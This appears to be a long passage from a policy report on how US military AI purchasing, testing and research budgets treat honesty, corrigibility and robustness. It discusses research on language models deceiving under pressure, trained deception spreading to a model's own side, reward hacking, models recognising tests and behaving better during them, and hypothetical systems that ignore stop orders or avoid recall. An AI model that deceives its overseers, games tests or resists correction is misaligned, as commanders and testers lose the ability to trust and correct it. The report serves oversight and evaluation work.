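The White House budget office (OMB) wrote the equivalent rules for the whole government. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) implements President Trump's order against "woke AI" and sets two principles for language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, which amounts to accuracy plus a rough form of calibration. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas".

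Agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its test scores, user guides, and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for benchmark scores on "bias, helpfulness, honesty, or accuracy". OMB therefore names honesty only as one item in an optional list, and the vendor does the scoring. Hickok (2026) criticises the reliance on vendors' own evaluations and the weak scrutiny of existing contracts. In August, EPIC (2026) and three other campaign groups called the principles ill-defined and urged the agency that handles much of the government's buying to drop them from its draft contract terms.

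The rules also exempt national security systems, so honesty is optional in a system that helps choose targets, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the rules there where practicable.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its guidance on 8 May. The Pentagon sent out contract templates on 20 October, though it may have changed some of its rules earlier. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the official who sent them called compliance with the White House directives mandatory but let each part of the Pentagon adapt the wording to its own purchases. Vendors show compliance by supplying documents.

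A government test might eventually replace some of that paperwork. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026) describes a plan by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies for a common testing system whose benchmarks vendors can't easily game. The features it lists include resilience on a poor network and resistance to adversarial prompts, but not honesty.

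### Guessing and refusing

Some of the best public evidence on a related problem, models giving wrong answers instead of declining to answer, comes from the commercial testing firm Artificial Analysis. It gives models factual questions and records what they do when they can't answer correctly. In its autumn 2026 tests, some leading models gave a wrong answer in at least half of those cases, and others did so far less often.

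If a staff officer asked 100 questions and a model couldn't answer 40 of them, answering 50 per cent of those 40 anyway would produce 20 wrong answers, and answering 5 per cent would produce two.

Artificial Analysis calls this figure the "hallucination rate". It measures guessing rather than lying. A model lies only if it internally represents one answer as true but gives another, and a wrong answer on this test could be a blind guess or a sincere mistake. The result still matters because a confident guess leaves a commander as badly off as a lie would.

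The Pentagon has also asked OpenAI for a model that rarely refuses requests. In a lawsuit, the government released contract text seeking "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI agrees that the Pentagon proposed this in a draft, but says that it rejected the clause and that the signed contract omits it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the released document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours.

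The clause was presumably aimed at models that refuse military work, which is different from admitting ignorance. But both are failures to answer, so a developer who trained carelessly against refusals could get a model that guesses more. A contract could prevent this by not counting "I don't know" as a refusal.

### Research under other names

From 2017 to 2021, DARPA's Explainable AI programme funded models that could give reasons for their decisions, so that users would know when to trust them. In *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program*, a review of the results, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual, but they could hinder people when they took too much effort to interpret.

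The Patriot crews who trusted their software too much lacked help with spotting errors. But an explanation is itself an output, and it can be persuasive without describing how the model reached its decision. The system that recognised 20 plywood vehicles could point to wheels and a gun barrel in each picture. To catch this, engineers would need to compare the explanation with the model's internal workings, which is closer to the interpretability research DARPA now wants from AI Forge.

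Military writing on trust often treats it as a problem of persuading people to use the machines. Defense One's *Will Commanders Trust Their New AI Weapons and Tools?*, a 2020 article on CSET's budget research, warns that operators who distrust an AI adviser would be reluctant to follow its recommendations, so the military would lose the speed it had paid for. The article also calls for transparent and auditable systems. Transparency and auditability are essential because a dishonest adviser does more damage the more people trust it.

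IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, funds a programme that comes closer to the commander's problem. IARPA's *BENGAL* sets out a two-year effort, begun in 2026, on the faults of language models. Research teams at IBM and four universities work on one or more of three topics:

- detecting and reducing hallucinations without losing the model's ability to draw sound inferences;
- stopping models from revealing secrets, including secrets that a user could piece together from harmless facts;
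- getting reliable answers from biased, incomplete or poisoned sources, partly by inferring what those sources intend.

Los Alamos National Laboratory will test the software independently, which is a stronger check than relying on vendors' documents, but the programme has been slow. IARPA requested proposals in November 2023, due in February 2024, and the teams began work roughly two years after submitting them. The agency's director said beforehand that it wanted to learn how bias enters models and how much they hallucinate, according to MeriTalk.

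BENGAL funds work on accuracy, secrecy and scepticism about sources. Deception appears mainly in the third topic, where the writer of a source is the deceiver. The first topic covers "misleading" output, which a team could stretch to include a model that has the correct information but still misleads, though the wording suggests errors.

Outside these programmes, a 2024 paper by Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth tested five language models in crisis wargames and found that all five gave answers inconsistent enough to differ in meaning. Those models are now old, but the finding complicates any test of honesty, because a model that changes its advice from one run to the next may have no settled view to misrepresent.

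A model used in a military headquarters is more likely to become dishonest through flattery than through malice. If it learns from its users' ratings, it can learn to tell commanders what they want to hear, as some staff officers do. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang et al., 2025) simulated an assistant that retrained itself on conversations with its users, and found that it became markedly less honest even when only a tenth of them were biased.

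The January strategy creates similar pressure. It calls for user feedback within days and fast updates, and it bases later funding mainly on each system's usage and mission impact. People may well use a planning system that agrees with them more than one that keeps finding flaws in their plans. Measuring mission impact should eventually correct for this, but in peacetime a bad plan can go years without being tested in combat.

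### How to test honesty

Hu and colleagues relied on a method that a military buyer could copy. The tester asks a question neutrally to establish what the model believes, then asks it again in a setting that gives the model a reason to answer differently. In their notation, the model M is dishonest if

M(x) = b but M(x_press) ≠ b,

where x is the neutral question, b is the model's belief and x_press is the same question asked under pressure. For example, a tester might ask a planning model how many days of fuel a brigade has and get the answer three. The tester then mentions that the general has already announced a five-day advance. If the model now reports five days of fuel, it has failed, whatever the true figure is.

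In another version, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the tester looks for answers that contradict a belief the model stated in that reasoning.

Researchers can also measure deception over a whole conversation. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compares human ratings with several measures of deception, including a count of false statements and the gap between the truth and what the listener believes by the end. Measuring that gap matters because a careful speaker can mislead without saying anything false. The paper also reports a training method that reduces deceptive dialogue. The lack of a perfect test therefore doesn't justify leaving honesty out of a requirement.

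### Lawful deception

Armies, unlike hospitals and banks, have a reason to want a dishonest machine. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions permits ruses of war such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It forbids perfidy, which includes killing an enemy after faking a surrender. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military's legal manual accepts the distinction. Using a model to write false radio traffic for an imaginary tank brigade would be lawful and valuable.

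Honesty means not trying to create false beliefs, so a model that deceives enemies is dishonest by definition, even if it is honest with its commanders. A military needs a model that is honest towards a particular audience, and it is hard to say who belongs to that audience. Commanders often hide a deception plan from most of their own troops, because prisoners talk and the enemy can intercept radio messages. A supply system may therefore have orders to mislead a lieutenant who asks where the tank brigade is. The system could honestly decline to answer, but refusing on that one subject would suggest there is something to hide.

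Current models are not expert deceivers by default. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) reports on 1,100 games of Among Us, in which AI agents playing hidden impostors tried to avoid detection in discussions. The impostors mostly equivocated rather than lying outright. They did so more under social pressure, and it rarely helped them win.

Training can improve on that, but perhaps only against a familiar opponent. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models on games with hidden roles. Training raised the hidden players' win rate from 51.9 to 74.4 per cent against one model but left it at 37.5 per cent against another. A military system trained against a simulated enemy could therefore learn to deceive the simulation but fail to deceive the real enemy.

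### Whether trained deception spreads

The main worry is that a model trained to deceive outsiders will start to deceive its own side. This could happen because training may give a model something like a character rather than a set of separate behaviours, and a character that lies to one audience could lie to others. The opposing argument is that people keep deception and honesty separate all the time. Poker players bluff at the table and still file honest tax returns, and a model trained on enough examples of both deception and honesty might learn the boundary as well as people do.

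Evidence that deception of enemies could spread to commanders comes mostly from experiments on other kinds of bad behaviour. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) summarises the best-known one, in which Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20 per cent of unrelated questions, up from none.

Hu and colleagues extended this to honesty by training small open models on faulty code, wrong mathematics or bad medical advice, then applying the pressure test. On one set of questions, a model trained on wrong mathematics scored 34.3 for honesty, against 56.9 for one trained on correct mathematics. The scores for bad and correct medical advice were 38.0 and 55.1. On another set, the model trained on wrong mathematics did not become less honest.

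They also mixed small amounts of bad medical advice into ordinary training data. A 1 per cent share lowered one model's honesty score by a quarter and another's by 8 per cent. On a separate test of deception, the second model did slightly better with 5 per cent bad data than with no extra training. Bad data can therefore make a model less honest, but the effect varied by model and test, and none of the models in these experiments was trained to deceive a specified enemy.

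*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* provides evidence that training involving deception doesn't make models lie more elsewhere. On an outside test of lying, the share of conversations with an outright falsehood fell from 62 to 47 per cent after training. But the trained agents also came to prefer accusations that the game's record couldn't refute, so the drop may reflect either more honesty or just more care about getting caught.

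A model's reason for its behaviour seems to matter. When researchers framed the insecure code as something a user had requested for teaching, the resulting models looked well behaved in standard tests. This suggests that a military would be sensible to tell the model, truthfully, that its own commanders ordered the deception and that the law allows it.

However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that versions of GPT-4.1 trained in this way misbehaved when a test question had a teaching theme like the one in training. The effect was not clear-cut in GPT-4o. If the pattern carried over to military models, a model taught to deceive under orders headed "deception operation" might report honestly about fuel and weather but give its own commander untrustworthy answers about the deception operation.

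*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a remedy for a related problem, in which developers tie bad behaviour to a particular instruction during training and the behaviour returns when someone restores or paraphrases the instruction. The remedy trains the model to respond to that instruction as it would without it. Most developers would count that as a complete success, but a military that used it to stop a model deceiving commanders would also lose the deception of enemies it wanted.

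It is also unclear whether this kind of training produces real deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that standard fine-tuning shapes what a model does more than what it believes, so it may produce a reflex instead of a strategy. A model that reports false positions whenever it sees a certain code isn't lying. Such a reflex is probably less likely to spread to other situations, but it is also less useful against an enemy who adapts.

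The evidence doesn't rule out a model that deceives only the enemy, but it gives no commander good grounds for assuming that a particular model will. There are ways to avoid relying on such a model:

- An officer can ask a model to draft a false message, check it and send it. The model then misleads nobody it reports to, and the officer decides who receives the message. This suits radio traffic and fake documents, but it is too slow for decoys that must react to an enemy radar within a second.
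- Fast decoys can run on a separate system that never reports to commanders. The system that does report can read a log of everything the decoys transmitted, so the force isn't fooled by its own signals.

A single agent that planned the deception, carried it out and reported on it would be more convenient to buy and use, but commanders would have to rely entirely on it deceiving only the enemy, which nobody can yet verify. Two separate systems share information less easily, however, and a planner that can't reason about lies will plan poor deceptions. But the reporting system can understand deception without having practised it, as a historian can. A requirement could therefore forbid training the same model both to deceive by its own judgement and to brief commanders.

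### Neglected, renamed or opposed

Much of what the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies fund under the heading of truth is accuracy, explanation or resistance to bad sources, and the purchasing rules add political neutrality. This focus is defensible because a model's hallucinations are more likely to harm a commander than its deliberate lies. Some of this work also helps with honesty indirectly. A model that admits uncertainty conceals less, and a good interpretability tool would help expose lies as well as mistakes.

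The narrower question of whether a model's report matches what the model itself represents as true is neglected. In the published rules, it is at most an optional score supplied by the seller. The likely reason is that a false answer looks the same in an after-action report whether the model was mistaken or lying, so officials record both as errors and pay for more accuracy. Lack of interest from commanders can't be the reason, since a planner that misleads its own headquarters is a military liability.

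The military's needs directly oppose honesty in AI only when it wants to deceive the enemy, and even then it has its own reasons to limit the deception. Intelligence services already separate the officers who run double agents from the analysts who rely on the agents' reports, because people who spend their days constructing a false picture can start to believe it or feed it to colleagues. Applying the same rule to models would require no new science, but someone would have to write it down before a vendor offers a single agent that both deceives the enemy and analyzes intelligence.

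## What military testing measures

A rule against training one model both to deceive enemies and to brief commanders would work only if someone could test whether a vendor had followed it. Pentagon testers have detailed instructions for measuring some properties of AI and almost none for others. The office that oversees their most realistic tests has lost about half its civilian posts since May 2025.

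### Who tests, and who can stop a programme

In developmental testing, the programme's staff and contractor check whether the system meets its specification and look for faults while engineers can still change the design. In operational testing, an agency that doesn't report to the programme manager has ordinary troops use the system in conditions as close to war as it can arrange. According to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from a watchdog group, the aim is to find out whether a weapon will be useful in combat, as well as whether it meets its specification. A developmental test of the invented drone might measure how far it drifts off course after ten minutes without a radio link. An operational test might reveal that a tired crew can't load the drone's map in the dark.

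Testers can't cancel a programme, but for the largest ones the law gives real influence to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The director must approve the test plan before operational testing begins, and must report the results to the defence secretary and Congress before full-rate production begins. The official who decides on production can still approve it after a damning report. Congress created the director's office in 1983, after scandals over M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests, according to an August letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

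These legal checks apply only to programmes above certain costs, and a $200 million AI contract, the size of Anthropic's, is well below the usual threshold. The director can add smaller programmes to an oversight list, but only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on a fast track called the middle tier were on it in February 2026. GAO recorded concerns that the services might be using fast tracks to avoid operational testing.

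Developmental testing has a weaker check. The under secretary for research approves test plans for the largest programmes and only advises on the others.

### The manual and the guidebook

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational testing of AI. Testers must judge whether the whole system is effective, suitable for use in the field, able to survive and, if it is a weapon, lethal. For the AI model inside the system, the manual lists accuracy, precision, recall and robustness against adversarial inputs.

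Suppose a model classifies 1,000 vehicles, ten of which are tanks. It labels twelve vehicles as tanks, eight of them correctly. Its accuracy is 99.4 per cent, because it classifies 994 vehicles correctly, but a model that never labelled any vehicle as a tank would still be 99 per cent accurate. The first model's precision, the share of vehicles labelled as tanks that are tanks, is 67 per cent, so a commander who strikes every vehicle with that label hits the wrong one a third of the time. Its recall, the share of tanks it finds, is 80 per cent.

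The manual sets demanding requirements for robustness. Testers keep a separate set of data that the developer never sees, and it includes examples unlike the training data. They must also attack the system with poisoned data and deceptive inputs, and try to extract information from it. To test controllability, they must find out whether users can predict what the system will do, notice when it misbehaves and react in time.

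However, the manual doesn't apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The department acknowledged this gap and promised to extend the manual once test procedures for them mature. For now, the manual excludes the language models in use at headquarters and the hypothetical drone that learned to avoid being recalled, which are the systems for which corrigibility and honesty matter most.

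The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers more kinds of AI, though it describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy". It says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Conventional testing samples a few altitudes or speeds, on the assumption that performance changes smoothly between them. A machine-learning model can fail badly between the tested points, so the guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Red teams or automated searches look for the worst cases, using the result of each test to choose the next.

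The table lists what the manual and the guidebook's technical chapters offer for each property.

| Property | What testers can measure |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Consistency and accuracy, with a call for new measures because software doesn't wear out like a machine part |
| Robustness | Accuracy, precision and recall on unfamiliar data; worst-case error; performance under attack |
| Controllability | Whether people notice misbehaviour and can switch the system off, with no numerical pass mark |
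| Steerability | No measure by that name; for autonomous weapons, how quickly engineers can reprogram the system |
| Corrigibility | No measure |
| Honesty | No measure, though testers look for inaccurate and made-up answers |

Measures of how well people and machines work as a team are also unfinished.

The guidebook comes closest to addressing corrigibility when it discusses reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Its example is an office that rewards staff for the number of forms they process and gets sloppily completed forms as a result. Yet the guidebook also calls the reward function the "natural metric" for a model trained by reinforcement learning, since any better metric would make a better reward. The invented drone would score very well on that metric because it avoids the radio and so avoids recalls, which earn no reward. Testers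 need a measure that the developer didn't train on, just as they need data that the developer hasn't seen.

Metamorphic testing, one of the guidebook's methods, could provide that measure. It checks how an output changes when the tester changes the input in a known way, so it works even when nobody knows the correct answer. Some changes should make no difference, such as the general's announcement in the earlier example of a model reporting a brigade's fuel. For the drone, a tester could simulate two routes that differ only in radio coverage, then swap the coverage. If the drone keeps choosing whichever route lacks radio coverage, it is probably avoiding the abort command. The Department of Defense presents the method as a way to find ordinary errors, but testers could also use it to test honesty and corrigibility at little extra cost.

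### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a system fails in a share p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a tester sees n clean trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would produce such a run only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes 2,995 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4,740.

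Small tests show much less about reliability than they seem to. The hypothetical drone completed 99 of 100 flights, but its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 4.7 per cent. A drone that fails once in 1,000 flights has a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 flights without a failure. A large buyer could afford 3,000 test flights at $500 each, or $1.5 million in total, but testing 3,000 missiles at $1 million each would cost $3 billion.

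Some failures are too rare to test this way. Patriot units shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties in Iraq in 2003, and demonstrating a lower rate would take 60,000 sorties without a friendly shootdown. Demonstrating that a weapon meets Carl Walske's limit of one nuclear detonation per million accidents would take three million crashes and fires without a detonation. If Sandia's two switches fail independently, 3,000 trials of each are roughly enough, but testing the switches one at a time can't confirm that independence.

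AI engineers can use runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a simpler, more dependable program when the AI model reaches a situation it can't handle. Testers then have to check the monitor, the backup program and the handover, and the combination can fail in ways that none of the parts would alone.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Three thousand flights over one range in one week provide less evidence than the same number under varied conditions. The count also applies to only one version of the model, since nobody can generally predict how much retraining will change its performance. If the Pentagon wants each new model within 30 days of its release, testers must run 100 trials a day to complete 3,000. A language model can answer 3,000 questions in an afternoon, but few test ranges could manage 100 realistic flights a day.

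### Faults that testers can't switch on

When testers turn on a jammer, they know that every flight tests resistance to jamming. Failures are also common. If jamming brings down 30 per cent of drones, there is a 97 per cent chance of at least one failure in ten flights.

Resistance to correction may appear only in rare circumstances. Suppose a planning model ignores an order to stop one time in ten when it has nearly finished a task, and never otherwise. If the order comes that late in one mission in 100, testers who don't know the pattern would see about one failure in 1,000 missions and would need about 3,000 missions without a failure to rule out such a rate. If they knew the pattern, they could create those circumstances in every trial, and about 30 trials would be enough. This hundredfold reduction in trials is a good reason to pay for red teams and interpretability research, even for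 a buyer who cares only about the cost of testing.

Other faults may be common in the field but impossible to see on the range. The drone that tends to fly into valleys could complete all 3,000 flights perfectly if the range is flat.

A capable model might also recognise a test and behave better during it. If it recognises nine tests in ten, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 real missions would occur only once in 10,000 tests, so testers would need about 30,000 clean trials. If it recognises every test, no number of trials is enough. The manual's hidden data stops developers from tuning a model to the test, but the model could still detect that a scenario looks artificial. DARPA includes this problem in AI Forge. The problem doesn't affect a simple model that finds tanks in photographs, because such a model can't recognise a test.

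### Cuts at the test office

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the operational test office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It previously had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to field weapons quickly. The order also ended the office's contractor support. According to the letter from the Office of Senator Warren, the budget cut was almost 80 per cent.

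The Pentagon later restored some of the posts. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025 (the letter gives 126), 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The cyber team fell from ten posts to five and recovered to nine, while the land warfare team fell from 19 to four and recovered only to five. The oversight list also shrank from 265 programmes to 173, for several reasons.

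GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Staff also lost access for about two months to the central store of test data, which a contractor had managed. GAO warned of a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

There is a reasonable case for a smaller office, since the services run the tests themselves and an extra layer of review takes time. Former defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding, but worried about losing independent oversight. The Drell panel had a similar worry about nuclear weapons in 1990. The Pentagon claimed savings of more than $300 million a year, but as of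 May 2026 it had not given Congress an analysis to justify the cuts. Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties.

Outsiders also now have a harder time checking the results. By the end of July 2026, the office had removed all of its unclassified annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the resulting congressional demands for answers.

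The cuts affected testing of every kind, including electronic warfare, so they are weak evidence that the military prefers robustness to corrigibility and better evidence that Hegseth valued speed more than independent testing. They may still do more harm to the neglected properties, because the office issued the AI manual less than six months before the cuts and now has about half as many civilian posts for extending it to generative AI.

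### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War calls for eliminating "blockers" to a list of activities that includes test and evaluation. The wording is ambiguous. Blockers to testing could be obstacles that slow testing, such as a shortage of ranges. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing is itself an obstacle. The second reading fits better, since the paragraph goes on to say that officials should weigh risks "as if we were at war".

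Hegseth told the under secretary for research to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board can't waive the law on operational testing of major programmes, but it can waive requirements in the AI manual and the guidebook, which are not laws. The same under secretary approves developmental test plans for the largest programmes, so one official oversees both those tests and the board that could waive them. The board doesn't appear to have published its decisions, and it may have dealt mainly with unnecessary paperwork.

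The strategy also sets up seven flagship projects, with monthly progress reports and first demonstrations due within six months. Officials measure the projects by how quickly they deploy systems, how much people use those systems and how the systems affect missions, but not by how often the systems fail. One project, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. These agents will probably rely on generative AI, which the manual on operational testing excludes.

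Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". To an AI researcher, that looks like a decision to deploy systems whose aims may differ from their users'. It could also mean that the Pentagon shouldn't wait for all its offices to agree. The line appears in a paragraph about adoption rates and cycle times, with nothing nearby about the goals of an AI system, and elsewhere the strategy uses "aligned" and "aligns" for policies that match one another. But the drafters were writing about AI and probably knew the technical meaning, and people more often call disagreement between offices a delay than a risk.

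The line seems slightly more likely to mean agreement among offices. Even then, it matters for safety, because testers and lawyers work in some of the offices whose objections could delay a deployment.

### The promised test methods and range

In June 2026, the White House called for standard AI testing methods and an AI test range in NSPM-11. Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to form a team by that month to develop a common framework for assessing AI models, including test procedures, and to create "sandboxes" where people can try AI systems in isolation.

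Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, explains why common methods would help. Each service now decides how large a sample it needs, which statistics it accepts and which attacks a system must withstand. If the Air Force certifies an AI system that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers don't even have to read the Air Force's results. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, also reports that clearing software for military networks routinely takes three to six months or longer. To meet the demand for new models within 30 days, officials must speed up the checks or skip some of them. Common standards would let testers reuse evidence, which could save time without making the checks less rigorous.

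The common testing system that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies want from industry could become a standard method if someone builds it. As of early December 2026, neither a finished set of methods nor a working AI range appears to be public, but six months is a short time to build a range, and some of the work may be classified.

### Khlaaf and West's criticism

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry's power, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that military AI should have to meet existing standards. They point to risk thresholds, such as Walske's limits, that nuclear engineers developed during the Cold War and that still shape how safety-critical systems are evaluated. Someone first decides how much risk is acceptable, and engineers then have to show that the system stays within it.

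Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over the first decision without any democratic process, and have justified vaguer methods by invoking an arms race and speculative risks to human existence. They call this "safety revisionism". They want foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, to pass the same kind of assurance as any other defence system.

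The Pentagon's testing manual sets no numerical limit on failures and excludes generative AI because the test procedures weren't ready. Yet in January 2026, Hegseth ordered leading AI models put "directly in the hands" of three million military and civilian staff. A conventional safety engineer would expect a missing test procedure to delay deployment, at least for uses where an error could kill someone.

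It is less clear that talk of AI safety caused the problem. Most of the guidebook's methods, such as runtime assurance, mathematical proof and hazard analysis, come from conventional engineering. Reward hacking is one of the few ideas in it that alignment researchers would recognise as their own. Hegseth justified the push for speed by citing the need to beat rivals, and did not mention existential risk. Khlaaf and West could answer that AI companies and safety organisations helped popularise the idea of an arms race.

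Alignment researchers could also reply that the older methods don't cover everything. A safety engineer usually starts from a specification, but a general-purpose model has no complete one. The engineer assumes that a valve or a switch won't behave differently because someone is testing it. Mathematical proof doesn't yet work at the scale of leading language models, which have billions of parameters. The Department of Defense cites a tool that verified a network of 10,000 neurons.

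Khlaaf and West's position implies that the military shouldn't use a system for a given purpose if nobody can show that it meets the threshold. Aviation follows roughly the same rule. A commander who thinks the enemy won't wait may reject the rule, but the disagreement is then about how dangerous delay is, which no test can settle.

The strictness could also depend on how the system is used. Courtney describes the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular setting. The case could be short for a language model that helps staff fill in leave forms, but for one that recommends targets, it would have to include evidence that the model reports honestly and accepts correction. Testers would first need a way to measure both.

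## What the budgets show

The Pentagon has to tell Congress where its research money goes, so any differences in how it funds safety properties such as honesty and corrigibility should be visible in its budget. The only systematic search of that budget for safety research appears to be six years old.

### Counting words in the 2020 budget

Every year the Pentagon sends Congress "justification books" that describe its research efforts and what they cost. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, CSET, 2020) is based on a search of the 2020 books of the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and DARPA. The search covered only the three early stages of research that the Pentagon calls science and technology.

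The books divide this work into programme elements. Each element contains projects, and each project contains smaller pieces of work that the researchers called components. The researchers found 143 elements, 674 projects and 2,312 components.

They then searched the descriptions for two lists of keywords. The autonomy list included "unmanned", "robot" and "swarm", but also very general words such as "algorithm" and "predictive". The AI list was mostly technical terms such as "neural network" and "reinforcement learning". On this basis they classed 789 components as autonomy research and 287 as AI research, with 198 in both groups.

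Only 18 of the 789 autonomy components (2.3 per cent) and 11 of the 287 AI components (3.8 per cent) mentioned "trust". From reading the descriptions, the researchers also judged that most programmes did not mention safety features such as robustness or interpretability. They did not give a figure for this, because words like "robust" and "security" are so common in military writing that a search would have picked up many programmes with no connection to AI safety. The experts they consulted, some of them inside the Pentagon, largely agreed with their judgement.

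The figures for "trust" are weak evidence about corrigibility or honesty. The word can simply mean a soldier's willingness to rely on a machine, and one Air Force project aimed to "understand, quantify, and calibrate trust factors" affecting airmen. A project can raise that willingness without making the machine more honest, and a project on machines that resist shutdown might never use the word. The totals of 789 and 287 are also uncertain, because managers may add fashionable AI terms to a description. A word count also gives a $1 million component the same weight as a $100 million one.

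The study found that most descriptions mentioned neither robustness nor any other safety property, which weakens the claim that militaries prefer robustness. DARPA led the safety work that the study did find. Its programmes included GARD, on adversarial inputs, and Explainable AI, which was more about whether people could understand their own machines.

Dollar totals are not much more informative than word counts. Adding up the AI components gives $5.9 billion for 2018 to 2020. The researchers' maximum estimate, which also includes whole elements and projects with AI terms in their descriptions, is $11.6 billion. The total for AI is therefore uncertain by about a factor of two, and a figure for one safety property within it would be even less certain.

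### The 2026 and 2027 requests

Repeating the count today would be harder because DARPA has reorganised its budget. In 2020, one of the three basic-research elements that CSET classed as AI was DARPA's "Defense Research Sciences". The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026), a table of every unclassified research line, lists $280 million for it in 2025 and nothing afterwards.

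DARPA requested $360.5 million in 2026 for a new budget element that includes some of its basic research. HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*, a summary on a site that tracks government contracts, lists AI assurance there alongside quantum technology, new materials and the prevention of bloodstream infections. According to HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*, a larger element of $1,733.5 million covers work ranging from ethical benchmarks for autonomous military systems to submarine propulsion. Neither summary gives a separate figure for the safety work.

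The justification books give dollar amounts for some individual efforts. For example, Forecast International's *DARPA’s Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026) reports $25 million for pairing DARPA's technical staff with experienced business leaders. With enough time, a team could therefore total the spending by safety property, but nobody appears to have published such a total.

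Congress gave these two elements most of what DARPA wanted. The first received $357.6 million and the second $1,618.1 million, including money from both regular appropriations and a separate budget act passed in 2025.

Only a few budget figures exist, each for a single programme. DARPA asked for $10 million for GARD in its last funded year. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract for SABER, which attacks military AI to find its weaknesses, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). AI Forge, the programme most relevant to control, has no published budget. These figures cannot show a trend, or even whether robustness gets more money than control.

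The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) gives a broader view of AI research across the government. The table shows its figures in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2024 actual | 2025 estimated | 2026 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 322.3 | 323.9 | 241.8 |
| Rest of the Pentagon | 359.4 | 429.9 | 340.3 |
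| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 550.0 | 549.4 | 412.0 |
| NIST | 41.6 | 47.1 | 47.8 |
| All federal agencies | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |

These figures leave out AI work that agencies filed under other headings, such as robotics. The council lists interpretability, controllability and steerability as research goals under security and resilience, along with adversarial attacks and AI-driven cyber threats, and gives no separate sum for any of them. An official could therefore spend that whole budget on adversarial attacks and still report it under the same heading as controllability.

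DARPA's request for AI research fell by a quarter in the year the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI. According to Almeida (2026), in *Pentagon's $13.4B AI Budget Sets Defense Spending Record*, the $13.4 billion included $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for vessels, $1.2 billion for software and integration, and only $0.2 billion for AI and automation technology itself. The money was a request, although Almeida describes it as committed. The Pentagon's table of research lines doesn't show how much of the request Congress granted, because it has no separate entry for autonomy and AI.

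The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon formed to develop and field autonomous systems, had $225.9 million in 2026. For 2027, the Department of War requested $54.6 billion for it, about 240 times as much and nearly eleven times DARPA's entire request. The budget line is formally for prototypes, but a sum that large is probably meant mostly for buying drones in large numbers.

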